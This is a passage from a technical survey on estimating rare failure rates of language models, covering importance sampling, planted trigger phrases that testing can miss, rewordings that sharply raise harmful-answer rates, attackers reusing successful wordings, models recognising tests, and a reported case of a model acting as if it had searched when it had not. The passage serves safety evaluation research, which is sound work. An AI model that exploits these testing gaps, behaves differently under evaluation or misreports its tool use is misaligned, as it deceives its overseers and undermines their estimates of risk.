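In one example, k was about 0.66, and estimates with unsmoothed weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws. Even with smoothing, halving the error at k = 0.7 takes about ten times as many samples, instead of the usual four times.

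Unlike the effective sample size, this diagnostic can detect signs that the sample missed larger weights. If the weights in a sample run 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, their pattern suggests that weights of 300 and 1,000 exist too. Small differences between a model and its altered version produce this kind of spread because they compound over the tokens of a response. The diagnostic should therefore be useful when failures differ gradually in how well the altered version covers them.

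Extrapolating from the tail of the weights cannot detect a separate kind of failure that leaves no trace in that tail. With the hidden phrase, the 95 largest weights belong to ordinary prompts and are all just under 2, so there is no tail to extrapolate. The same holds in the run that finds the phrase, because a weight depends on how the tester chose the prompt, not on how the model responded.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend also fitting the curve to weights adjusted for the quantity of interest. For a yes-or-no outcome, their formula multiplies the weight of each failure by √2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. This adjustment makes hardly any difference when ordinary prompts have weights 10,000 times as large as those of the failures. A tester could fit the curve to the failures alone, but with ten failures, their rule for choosing the tail would select only two weights, far too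 few to estimate the tail's shape.

### When a small change of wording changes the failure rate

No check can rule out a hidden trigger from the weights alone, so the tester must assume something about untested inputs. The most natural assumption is that similar prompts lead to failure about equally often. If this were true, a sample that included something close to every common prompt would be unlikely to miss much. The assumption fails when a model's behaviour is non-smooth, meaning that small changes to the input greatly change the probability of failure.

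Angell and colleagues found strong signs of non-smooth behaviour. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the tested models' safety training. The rewordings generally kept the meaning of the original. Angell and colleagues then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. They report results for two requests, one asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender and the other how to spread xenophobic attitudes:

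| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in ten million | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 in ten million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in ten million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the more harmful version of the gender request replaced "because of" with "on account of" and asked for strategies. These two changes made a harmful answer 10,000 times as likely.

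The table shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording changes the probability by less. The low figures are much less certain than the high ones. Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the models on the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared about as quickly as expected. A figure of five in a trillion is too low to check that way. An estimate that low could result from poor coverage, if the altered model rarely produced the kind of harmful answer the original would give. Some of the apparent jumps between wordings may therefore be errors in the estimates. But much of the effect must be real, because direct sampling confirmed high probabilities for several rewordings and rarely produced harmful answers on the original wordings.

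A test that uses one wording per request could be badly wrong. Suppose one wording in 25 fails 28% of the time and the others fail about 1.3 times in ten million. The average failure rate across all wordings is then about 1.1%. A tester who chose one wording at random would miss the dangerous wording 96% of the time and report a rate more than 80,000 times too low, even if they measured their chosen wording accurately.

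Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst failure probability in a large set of requests from a smaller set. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and used the failure probabilities estimated there to predict the worst one in the rest. This suggests that the spread of risk can be predictable even when the risk of a particular wording is not. However, nearly every request in the larger set had a rewording in the smaller one, so the experiment did not test what happens when an unfamiliar kind of request appears in deployment.

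### Searches that need a path to follow

Non-smooth behaviour makes a good biased distribution harder to build as well as harder to check. The methods in earlier sections mostly find failures by following a score that rises as the input or response gets closer to failing.

Wu and Hilton's gradient method cannot capture interactions between tokens. If a phrase triggers failure only when all of its words are present, the gradient at a prompt with none of them may not show that the combination matters. The method may then not make those words more common, and may even make them rarer. A network trained to predict failures, like the one Uesato and colleagues used, can also miss a dangerous wording if it closely resembles thousands of harmless ones in the training data.

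Random walks that change one token at a time get stuck for the same reason. Suppose failure requires two unusual words and neither raises the score by itself. A walk that adds one of them will probably replace it before adding the other. The bias towards high scores helps only after the walk has found the combination by chance.

Comparing several walks does not reveal missed failures, because walks that all explore the same harmless region agree. Yang and colleagues caution that walks can pass the Gelman–Rubin check without recording a single failure. The estimate is then zero, which makes a tester suspicious, but if the walks find one common kind of failure and miss the others, the estimate looks normal.

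The overlap check in umbrella sampling compares only the scores of prompts in neighbouring windows. A prompt with a hidden trigger may score as low as an ordinary prompt. Strongly biased windows then sample it less often, as they do other low-scoring prompts, and only the unbiased window samples it at its natural frequency. Every pair of neighbouring windows can therefore overlap, from ordinary text to the most alarming text, even if no sample contains the trigger.

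Chemists face a version of this problem when they simulate a molecule changing from one shape to another. They hold the molecule near each point along the path in a separate simulation, called a window. Some other part of the molecule, such as a slowly rotating side group, may stay in one position in every window because an energy barrier separates it from a second position. If the second position matters, the simulations miss it even though the windows still overlap. Sampling prompts with ordinary wording can miss a trigger in much the same way.

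Chemists know more about their systems than testers of language models do. A chemist has an explicit formula for the energy, which changes gradually as atoms move, and can often tell from a molecule's structure which bonds rotate slowly or which groups get in each other's way. This helps the chemist choose a coordinate to bias, and a second one to try if the results look suspicious, though the choice can still be wrong. There is no comparable theory of which prompt features separate safe behaviour from failure in a language model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses readability partly because it requires none of the specialist knowledge that a safety problem would. To find the hidden phrase, a tester would need to know which feature to vary, which is nearly the same as knowing the trigger.

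### Mixing in ordinary samples

The main defence, which Kim and colleagues used for their mathematics problems, is to draw part of the sample from the target distribution itself. Hesterberg called the result a defensive mixture. If a share a of the samples are ordinary, the combined distribution is

q(x) = a·p(x) + (1 − a)·g(x),

where p is the target distribution and g is the distribution that favours failures. Since q(x) is at least a·p(x), the weight p(x)/q(x) can never exceed 1/a. With half the samples ordinary, no weight can exceed 2.

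The limit applies to failures that nobody has thought of, and it also caps the error. For N tests and a failure rate of μ, the mixture's relative standard error is at most 1/√(aNμ), about what its aN ordinary tests would give alone. The two-group example already uses this defence, because half of its tests come from ordinary traffic. Its relative standard error is 12, just under the maximum of about 13.

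Without those ordinary tests, all 1,000 prompts would come from the dangerous group and the phrase could never appear. The average estimate over many runs would then be two in a million instead of 12. However, including the ordinary tests raises the relative error for failures on dangerous prompts from 22% to 31%.

It matters a great deal whether the tester mixes whole responses or individual tokens. To mix whole responses, the tester generates half of them with the original model and half with an altered version, then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by the average of its probabilities under the two models. No weight can exceed 2, however long the response is.

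With Angell and colleagues' token-by-token blend, the limit for a response of L tokens is (1/a)ᴸ. The table gives the limits for some possible settings.

| How the tester mixes the two models | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|
| Half of the responses from the original | 2 |
| Equal blend for the first 20 tokens, then the original alone | about 1 million |
| 90% original at every token, 200 tokens | about 1.4 billion |
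| Equal blend at every token, 200 tokens | about 10⁶⁰ |

This is because an equal blend is like tossing a coin at every token to decide which model writes it. The chance that the original writes all 200 tokens is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so the blend contains practically no ordinary responses. Real weights will rarely come near these limits, because the altered model would have to make nearly every token of a response extremely unlikely. But a guarantee is meant to cover unfamiliar failures. The token-by-token blend ensures that the estimate is unbiased but gives almost no guarantee of how accurate it will be with 1,000 samples.

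A tester could combine the two approaches by generating half of the responses with the blend and the rest with the original model. This requires no new tools, because the tester already calculates each response's probability under both models.

Even the stronger kind of mixture does not guarantee that a rare failure will appear in the sample. Suppose all 500 ordinary tests in the example pass. If unknown failures occurred on 0.6% of prompts in ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that their rate is below about 0.6%. This bound is 3,000 times the estimate of two in a million. The tester would need about 1.5 million ordinary tests to lower it to two in a million, and reweighting was supposed to avoid running that many.

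Yang and colleagues ran into the same limitation when training their altered model. They tried using responses written by the original model to calculate the penalty for straying from it, which should have preserved every kind of response the original favours. But for a token that appears about once in a billion responses, the altered model still concentrated on a few ways of producing it, because the original's responses contained almost no examples of that token.

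### What would justify a tighter bound

The figure of 0.6% is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose the tester knows that no unseen kind of failure has a weight above W. If N tests reveal no such failure, then with 95% confidence the total rate of unseen failures is below about

3W/N.

Unseen failures probably make up less than 3/N of the biased distribution, and none of them has a weight above W, so their true rate is probably below 3W/N. With a weight limit of 2 and 1,000 tests, this bound is 0.6%. If the tester could be sure that every failure came from the dangerous group, W would be 0.0002 and the bound would be 0.6 in a million, which is 10,000 times tighter.

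To get a useful bound, the tester has to assume that the biased distribution makes every important kind of failure much more common, including kinds that nobody has seen. The observed weights cannot support this assumption because they belong only to failures that the biased distribution produced, so the tester has to justify it from knowledge of the system.

Testers sometimes have such knowledge. For example, if the surrounding software lets an agent delete data only by issuing one particular command, every deletion must include that command. The tester would still have to show that the biased distribution makes the command more common in all the situations where the agent might use it. If the altered model issued it often in one kind of task but almost never in another, the sample would contain almost no deletions from the second kind.

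A tester could also assume that behaviour is smooth, meaning that every failure-prone prompt has failure-prone neighbours that a search could find. The rewording experiment is evidence against this, at least when neighbours are prompts with the same meaning and slightly different words. Another measure of similarity, perhaps based on a model's internal activations, might work better, but the tester would have to show that prompts close to a hidden trigger by that measure are also failure-prone.

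Failures found by other means provide a more direct check. Beh and colleagues' condition concerns failures drawn from deployment, and users may report some of these once a model is in use. The tester can calculate the weight each reported failure would have had under the biased distribution. If all the weights are low, the distribution covers the failures that occur in deployment. If 30 randomly chosen failures included none with a high weight, the tester could say with 95% confidence that poorly covered kinds make up less than about 10% of the failure rate. In the hidden-phrase example, five-sixths of real failures involve the phrase, so three randomly chosen failures would include at least one with the phrase 99.5% of the time.

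User reports are not a random sample, however, because people notice and report some failures much more readily than others. A model that subtly misleads its users may generate no reports. The check also comes too late for a failure so harmful that it must not happen even once. Before release, a developer could give the same model to a second team with a different method of finding failures, then calculate the weights of the failures that team found. A high weight would show that the first distribution had a gap. If the weights were all low, that would be reassuring only to the extent that the second team was likely to find failures the first had missed, and two teams that start from known dangerous topics could easily overlook the same harmless-looking phrase.

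## How far the estimates have been checked against known rates

Since the weights can't show whether the sample missed a kind of failure, the best evidence for a method is that it gives the right answer when the rate is already known. For very rare failures, establishing the true rate by ordinary sampling takes a lot of computation. Confirming a rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes a hundred billion samples. Based on Yang and colleagues' timings, generating them on one data-centre graphics processor would take about 15 years with GPT-2 Small writing 10-token responses and about 160 years with Gemma-2, and both models are tiny by commercial standards.

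### Billions of cheap tests

Wu and Hilton minimized the compute per test by using models with at most four layers and making each test a single next-token prediction. This let them run 4.3 billion random strings per distribution. The same strings provide counts for every possible target token.

In a run of about 4.3 billion samples, a target with a rate of one in 100,000 appears about 43,000 times, which is enough to measure its rate to within 0.5%. A target with a rate of one in a billion appears about four times, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of its measured rate at about 48%. The reference rates are accurate to within 10% only above roughly one in 40 million.

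The rarest reference rates are also somewhat too high on average, because Wu and Hilton chose targets by their measured rates. A token with a true rate of one in two billion should appear about twice, but about 7% of the time it appears five or more times, which is enough to qualify as a target.

This noise is too small to explain the methods' errors. It reaches about 0.2 orders of magnitude for the rarest targets, while the spread of the methods' errors across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu also reran the splitting and activation-recombining methods on the same targets and got similar answers each time. Most of the error therefore comes from the method and the target, and averaging more runs would not remove it.

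### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues compared their steered estimates with failure rates measured from 10,000 ordinary responses to each harmful request. A sample of that size gives a rate accurate to 10% only if the model fails at least 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

Many of the estimates could not be checked against a nonzero rate. In 10,000 attempts per request, Phi-4 gave no harmful answer to 73% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B gave none to 82%. The true rate for each of these requests is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the comparison can still reveal an estimate that is far too high. It cannot reveal an estimate that is too low, which is the usual result when a biased distribution misses a kind of failure. The published comparison also plots every estimate below one in a million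 at one in a million, so disagreements in that range do not show.

The estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 is far too low to check this way, because at that rate ordinary sampling would produce about one failure in 200 billion responses.

### Calculating the rate of a chosen token

Yang and colleagues chose failures whose rates they could calculate another way. In most of their tests, a response counts as a failure if it contains a particular token, v. Because v can first appear at only one position in a response, the failure rate is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that v first appears there.

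A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token as it writes. If v has not appeared yet, the model's own figure for v is the exact chance that it comes next. Each ordinary response y therefore contributes

Σ p(v | tokens before position ℓ), summed over the positions ℓ that v has not yet appeared before,

and the average contribution over many responses is the failure rate. Suppose a three-token response does not contain v, but the model gave v probabilities of 1, 4 and 2 in a billion at the three positions. An ordinary count would record zero for this response, whereas the formula records 7 in a billion.

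Yang and colleagues used about a million ordinary 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small to estimate one token's rate of appearance, 4 in a billion, to within 0.74%. Matching that precision by counting appearances would have taken more than four trillion responses. The same million responses also give the rate of every other token in the vocabulary.

These error figures can also be too low, because they are calculated from the spread among the sampled responses. For example, a token might be almost certain to follow an opening that the model writes once in 100 million responses, and otherwise appear once in a billion. Its true rate would be 11 in a billion, but a sample of a million responses would have a 99% chance of not including the opening, and the estimate would then be one in a billion. The altered models offer some protection because they write the rare tokens often, so a disagreement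 between them and the reference might reveal such an opening.

The calculation helps less with combinations of tokens, because it removes only the randomness of the last token needed. If a failure requires three tokens, an ordinary response must already contain two of them to contribute to the estimate. With 512,000 responses, the two rarest combinations had rates of 1.3 and 3.7 in a million, with relative standard errors of 7% and 9% respectively. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues counted failures directly. Their lowest reference rates, 9 in 100,000 for GPT-2 Small and 6 in 100,000 for Gemma-2, are based on about 44 and 32 failures respectively.

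The equivalent calculation isn't feasible for harmfulness. A judge decides whether a whole answer is harmful, so the model's next-token probabilities don't directly give the chance that the finished answer will be harmful. Computing that chance at each point would require adding up the probabilities of all the harmful continuations, and GPT-2 Small can write about 10⁴⁷ different responses of just 10 tokens. A tester could still remove the randomness of the final token, but by then it is nearly always clear whether the answer is harmful.

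Wherever this calculation is accurate, a tester can use it directly and does not need a biased distribution. The best-checked estimates are therefore for failures for which the method is unnecessary. It is also unusually easy to write a good training signal for these failures.

### How the scoring decides the winner

Checking an estimate against a known rate requires choosing how to score the error. The scores below differ sharply in how much they penalize estimates that are ten times too low, ten times too high, or zero.

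| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 30 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | about 3,000 |
| Error in orders of magnitude | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The two Shifted-Power Bregman penalties for zero assume a true rate of one in a billion.

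Relative squared error, (estimate/μ − 1)², where μ is the true rate, hardly penalizes underestimates. A program that always returned zero would score 1. With 128 samples and a true rate of one in ten billion, ordinary sampling has an expected score of about 78 million, because the rare run that finds a failure gives a huge overestimate. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in one set of tokens, where the token with the worst estimates, which were mostly too low, also showed the largest improvement in squared error over ordinary sampling.

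Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is

μ/estimate − ln(μ/estimate) − 1.

The loss penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. To deal with zero estimates, a fitted curve turns each estimate x into axᶜ + b, with a, b and c chosen separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss. A method whose estimates were always a hundred times too low would therefore score almost perfectly, because a could be set to 100. The scores measure how well a method tracks differences between targets, but a tester who does not know the true rates also needs the estimates themselves to be accurate.

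The replacement that Parulekar and Liu proposed in July 2026, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such fit. In its basic form it is

μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from μ to the estimate.

The integral adds up a penalty for every value between the true rate and the estimate, and the division makes the penalty larger for values near zero. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction give nearly equal losses, and higher values of α penalize underestimates more. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula equals the Itakura–Saito loss.

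The penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on the choice of ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero gets the same penalty as about ten estimates that are each ten times too low when the true rate is one in a billion. When the true rate is one in 100,000, it gets the same penalty as more than a thousand such estimates. The ranking of methods did not change when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

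Raising α generally moved the lead from splitting to the activation-recombining method, which tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had ranked that method below both of their importance sampling methods. Without the fit, and with a finite penalty for estimates of zero, the activation-recombining method became splitting's strongest competitor. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but that preference reflects which errors are worse and does not make the estimates more accurate.

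Yang and colleagues measure error in orders of magnitude and report the 95th percentile over repeated runs. A score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. With 128 samples per estimate, their method averaged a score of 1.17, or a factor of about 15, on 60 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million. The repeated runs for each token all use the same trained model, so they do not measure how much the result would change if that model were retrained.

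A percentile also doesn't measure the errors in the remaining 5% of runs. In the earlier example of a hidden phrase, the true rate was 12 in a million and most runs reported 2. With 4,000 tests per run, about 98% of runs would miss the phrase. Nearly all of their estimates would still be within a factor of ten of the true rate, so the method would meet the factor-of-ten standard while routinely missing five-sixths of the failures. A stricter standard would catch this only if someone already knew the true rate.

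### Methods tested against each other

When Yang and colleagues tested the Nottingham group's random walk, it found no examples of the three rarest tokens. This is only limited evidence against the method, because the bias made the most common token just 1.7 times as frequent, so the walk differed little from ordinary sampling. With the same 128,000 responses, ordinary sampling would have had only about a 20% chance of finding the least rare of the three missed tokens. For a token with a rate of 11 in a million, the walk and the trained model gave nearly equal estimates of 7.4 and 7.5 in a million.

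Each method produced one estimate per token, so there is no measure of spread. Dorman and colleagues reported probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for their own readability scores, and no one has an independent reference to check them against.

Yang and colleagues also tried a form of twisted sampling on ten tokens with rates between one in a million and one in a billion. On average it was slightly less efficient than ordinary sampling. However, they scored partial responses by looking two tokens ahead instead of training a predictor of failure, which is the central part of the original method.

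Liu and colleagues compared their weighted ensemble with a steered model and with twisted sampling on toxic stories, using 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The table gives rates per million. Its last column is the spread between runs divided by the square root of 40, which is how far chance alone would typically move the average.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Standard error of the average |
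|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble (version with the smallest spread) | 12.9 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Steered model | 16.7 | 37.2 | 5.9 |
| Twisted sampling | 13.7 | 43.1 | 6.8 |
| Reference | 12.4 | – | 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues report relative errors of 4%, 35% and 10% for the three methods, based on these averages. The differences mean very little, because all three averages are within one standard error of the reference, and the reference comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million. The spreads are better evidence and favour the weighted ensemble, but one or two very high estimates can account for much of the spread in a sample of this size. There is also some doubt about the number of runs, because the reported shares of zero estimates for the weighted ensemble, such as 2.9% and 91.2%, are impossible with 40 runs but would fit 34.

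The five-run test on harmful requests covered three categories, with failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The best version of the weighted ensemble gave average estimates that were 14% too low, 16% too low and 26% too high, respectively. This is no clear improvement on ordinary sampling, whose typical errors are 9%, 7% and 28%.

Twisted sampling did far worse. Its average estimates were 54% and 79% too low in the first two categories, and it found no failures in the third, where ordinary sampling would have found about 13. A badly trained predictor seems a more likely cause than a limit of the method. All four methods in the test, including a second version of the weighted ensemble, gave estimates below the reference in both of the more common categories. Noise in the references is too small to explain this, so the researchers may have measured the references differently from how they ran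 the methods.

In all these comparisons, researchers with a new method also set up the methods they compared it with. This can unintentionally skew the results, because a group usually knows the best settings for its own method from long use but knows a rival's mainly from a paper. That may be why Liu and colleagues got much worse results from steering than Angell and colleagues did, on requests from the same benchmark and with one of the same models. A group with no method of its own would be better placed to test this explanation.

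### What has been verified

For each kind of failure, the next table gives the lowest rate that researchers have compared with a reference, and the reference's relative standard error at that rate.

| Kind of failure | Models | Lowest rate checked | Error of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token as the top prediction after random tokens | 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | 48% |
| One token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (10 tokens only) | 1 in a billion | about 1% |
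| Three words in a response of 10 tokens | GPT-2 Small | 1.3 in a million | 7% |
| Profanity, according to a simple classifier | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | 6 in 100,000 | 18% |
| Toxic story, according to a trained classifier | 33 million parameters | 12 in a million | 28% |
| Harmful answer to a request | Llama-3.1-8B and four others | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |

There is good evidence that a trained biased model can estimate the rate of a chosen token down to one in a billion, at least in small models and short responses. For harmful answers, there is reasonable evidence that steering works at rates near 1%. The lowest rate checked for harmful answers is one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the lowest for single tokens, and the check at that rate can catch only gross errors. None of these experiments verifies an estimate for a harmful answer at one in a million, in a model of any size.

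### Tests that would settle more

Researchers could improve these checks somewhat with no more computing power than they have already used. Angell and colleagues generated about 3.1 million ordinary responses per model, spread over 313 requests. The same number of responses to a single request would have measured a rate of one in 30,000 to within 10%.

For rarer failures, a tester could calculate a lower bound on the true rate. The model's token probabilities give the exact chance that it starts its answer with a particular phrase, such as "Sure, here are the steps". The tester can then force that opening 1,000 times, let the model continue, and have the judge count the harmful answers. If the opening has a probability of one in ten million and 800 of the answers are harmful, harmful answers with this opening occur about 8 times per 100 million responses, to within about 2%. The true rate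 is at least this high because other openings can only add to it. Comparing an estimate with this lower bound can reveal that the estimate is too low, an error that ordinary references miss, but it can't confirm that the estimate is right.

Planting failures in a model would test the harder case, where a trigger in the prompt causes the failure. One team would write a program that generates realistic prompts and puts a chosen phrase in exactly one of every ten million. It would train a model to fail when the phrase appears, then test prompts containing the phrase to measure how often the model fails on them. A second team, which knows neither the phrase nor its subject, would estimate the overall failure rate. Some phrases should be about obviously dangerous subjects and others about harmless ones. Half of the phrase should have a partial effect in some cases and no effect in others, because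 many search methods rely on partial effects.

Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar check by giving about 0.15% of inputs a high chance of failure, but they were testing forecasts, and their planted failures were much more common. Yang and colleagues want benchmarks with more realistic failures and precise reference rates, and call building them "an entire research topic of its own".

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to respond to a phrase could leave a distinct trace in its activations, which a steered model might pick up even if its designers knew nothing about the phrase. A method could therefore find every planted trigger and still miss failures that arose on their own, though missing most of the planted triggers would indicate a serious problem with the method.

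## Which inputs and which definition of failure the rate describes

An estimate could pass every such check and still mislead a developer, because it applies only to the prompts the tester set out to represent and the outputs the judge counted as failures. The same model has a different failure rate with different users, or under a stricter or looser judge.

### Prompts without a known probability

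To reweight prompts one by one, a tester needs p(x), the probability that a user will send prompt x. No formula gives p(x) for real users, and counting past traffic can't provide a useful estimate for most prompts. A short greeting may appear in a company's logs thousands of times, but most longer prompts appear once or never, so counting would give nearly all of them the same probability or zero.

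One way around this is to have a program write the prompts. Their probabilities are then known exactly, as they are for Wu and Hilton's strings of independent tokens, and using a language model to play the user would give more realistic text. But the failure rate then describes only the program's prompts. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write their queries, and they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test could partly reduce the difference between the two, though it would not capture changes over time.

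A benchmark avoids the problem by fixing a list of requests, such as the 313 that Angell and colleagues used. This is a fair way to compare models, but the list doesn't show how often people make such requests. If a model fails on one in 1,000 of them, and one in 10,000 real prompts is a request of this kind, these requests might add one in ten million to the overall failure rate, but only if users' wordings fail as often as the benchmark's. Angell and colleagues call an estimate for a single query a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment, because rewording a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

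A developer with access to logs can do better by using a classifier to sort past prompts into groups by how risky they look, then counting what share of traffic falls into each group. The tester samples as in the two-group example, taking more from the risky groups. The weights depend only on each group's share of the traffic and of the sample, so nobody has to calculate p(x). The classifier's mistakes don't bias the estimate, because a dangerous prompt in the ordinary group still counts as part of that group's traffic. They do make the estimate noisier, because such a prompt has a large weight.

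### Precedents on social media

Social media companies have used this approach to measure rule-breaking content. Their usual measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to such content. Facebook (2019) says it samples content in proportion to views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Reviewers then label the sample.

That account does not mention oversampling likely violations, but Facebook has publicly released a tool, *ml_sampler*, that does this. If a classifier scores one item at 1.0 and another at 0.5, the tool samples the first twice as often and gives it half the weight. Its documentation uses the prevalence of spam as an example but does not link the tool to Facebook's published prevalence figures. In a demonstration, sampling in proportion to the score gave the narrowest error bars with a good classifier and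 wider ones with a poor classifier. Spreading the sample evenly across the range of scores was a safer compromise.

Google has described its method for YouTube more fully. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, uses past reviews to estimate what fraction of videos at each classifier score break the rules, then oversamples in proportion to the square root of that fraction. This is the rule that Uesato and colleagues used for simulated driving. The overall rate is the sum, over all groups of videos with similar scores, of

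(group's share of traffic) × (share of the group's reviewed videos that break the rules).

If past samples from a low-scoring group contained no violations, the program may set that group's rate to zero, never sample it again, and so miss any violations that appear there later. To prevent this, the YouTube method can draw between a tenth and half of the sample from ordinary traffic, a defence Kim and colleagues also used.

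Pinterest runs such a system every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system multiplies each item's views by a risk score to decide how often to sample it, and a language model labels the sampled items. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's weekly rate. Whenever it updates the risk model, it checks that samples based on the old and new scores give the same estimate to within statistical error. Testers of language models could compare two biased distributions in the same way, though samples from both might miss the same failures.

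A platform must also decide what to count. On YouTube, every uploaded video can count equally, or each can count in proportion to its views. For a language model, the units might be responses, conversations or users. If one response in a million fails and each conversation contains ten responses, up to one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure. A rate per response also gives one customer whose software sends a million prompts a day as much weight as a million people who send one each.

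These systems measure content that people have already seen, and violations are fairly common for this subject, often around one view in 1,000. A developer usually wants the failure rate of a model that nobody has used yet.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has estimated such rates from real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grading to the new model's real traffic to check the forecast rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

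Across the GPT-5 models studied, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

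Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as how the model's tools responded. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error from using the earlier model's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. So "the same prompt" has to mean everything the model receives, including its instructions, files and tool results.

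The rates also describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers, software developers using the programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A failure common in the excluded traffic could be absent from the estimate.

All of this used ordinary sampling. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. For such failures they propose skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for the bias, citing work by Wu and Hilton and by Angell and colleagues. Grouping the logged prompts by risk would be a natural way to skew the sample.

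Outside researchers don't have the logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat prompts instead raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, a surprisingly small increase for such old data. But the misbehaviour in this test mostly occurred between a few times and a few hundred times per 100,000 responses. Rarer failures may depend on rare prompts that a public collection lacks.

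### When the users change

In the two-group example, dangerous prompts made up 0.01% of traffic and the model failed on 2% of them, for a rate of two in a million. If the model stays the same but dangerous prompts become 100 times as common, they make up 1% of traffic and the failure rate rises to 200 in a million. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that is 500,000 daily failures instead of 5,000.

A tester who has kept each group's results can correct for this without new tests by putting the new traffic shares into the formula. A company could update the shares daily, since sorting prompts takes far less computation than answering them.

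The correction assumes that prompts within each group stay the same. If the new dangerous prompts come from more determined users and cause failures 10% of the time, the true rate is 1,000 in a million, five times the corrected estimate. Users may also change their behaviour to avoid the classifier. Yi Liu warns that people who break YouTube's rules might upload more videos that its classifiers find hard to detect, which would raise the violation rate among low-scoring videos. Using recent data reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

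Failure rates can change considerably within a few months. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of it. They list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits as possible causes of further changes. New abilities are even harder to account for, because if a new model can control a user's computer and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no prompts that test this.

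### Deliberate attackers

A failure rate averaged over users is a poor guide to how often an attacker can make the model fail, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random. In the rewording experiment, one version of a request made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmfully 28% of the time. If ordinary users send that wording once in a billion prompts, it adds only about 0.3 in a billion to the failure rate, but an attacker who knows the wording gets a harmful answer after about four attempts.

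Attackers can also repeat a prompt that seldom works. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one. The probability of failure on the worst prompts is therefore more useful here than the average, which is one reason Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many queries. Their forecasts still assume that attackers draw queries from a fixed distribution and learn nothing from earlier attempts.

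An attack that works may also spread. If the wording above became popular enough to make up one prompt in 10,000, it would contribute 28 failures per million prompts, 100,000 times as many as before. An estimate that was correct when the tester made it could be far too low within a day.

### Prompts that the model recognises as tests

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers report on OpenAI's alignment blog that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Whether it spoils a reweighted estimate depends on where the test prompts come from.

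Reweighting is safe if every test prompt is one that deployment could produce, with the same instructions, tools and conversation history. The biased distribution changes only how often each prompt appears, which doesn't affect a model that handles each conversation separately. A real prompt may still look like a test, perhaps because the user was testing the model. The model will respond to that prompt the same way in deployment, so its response should count.

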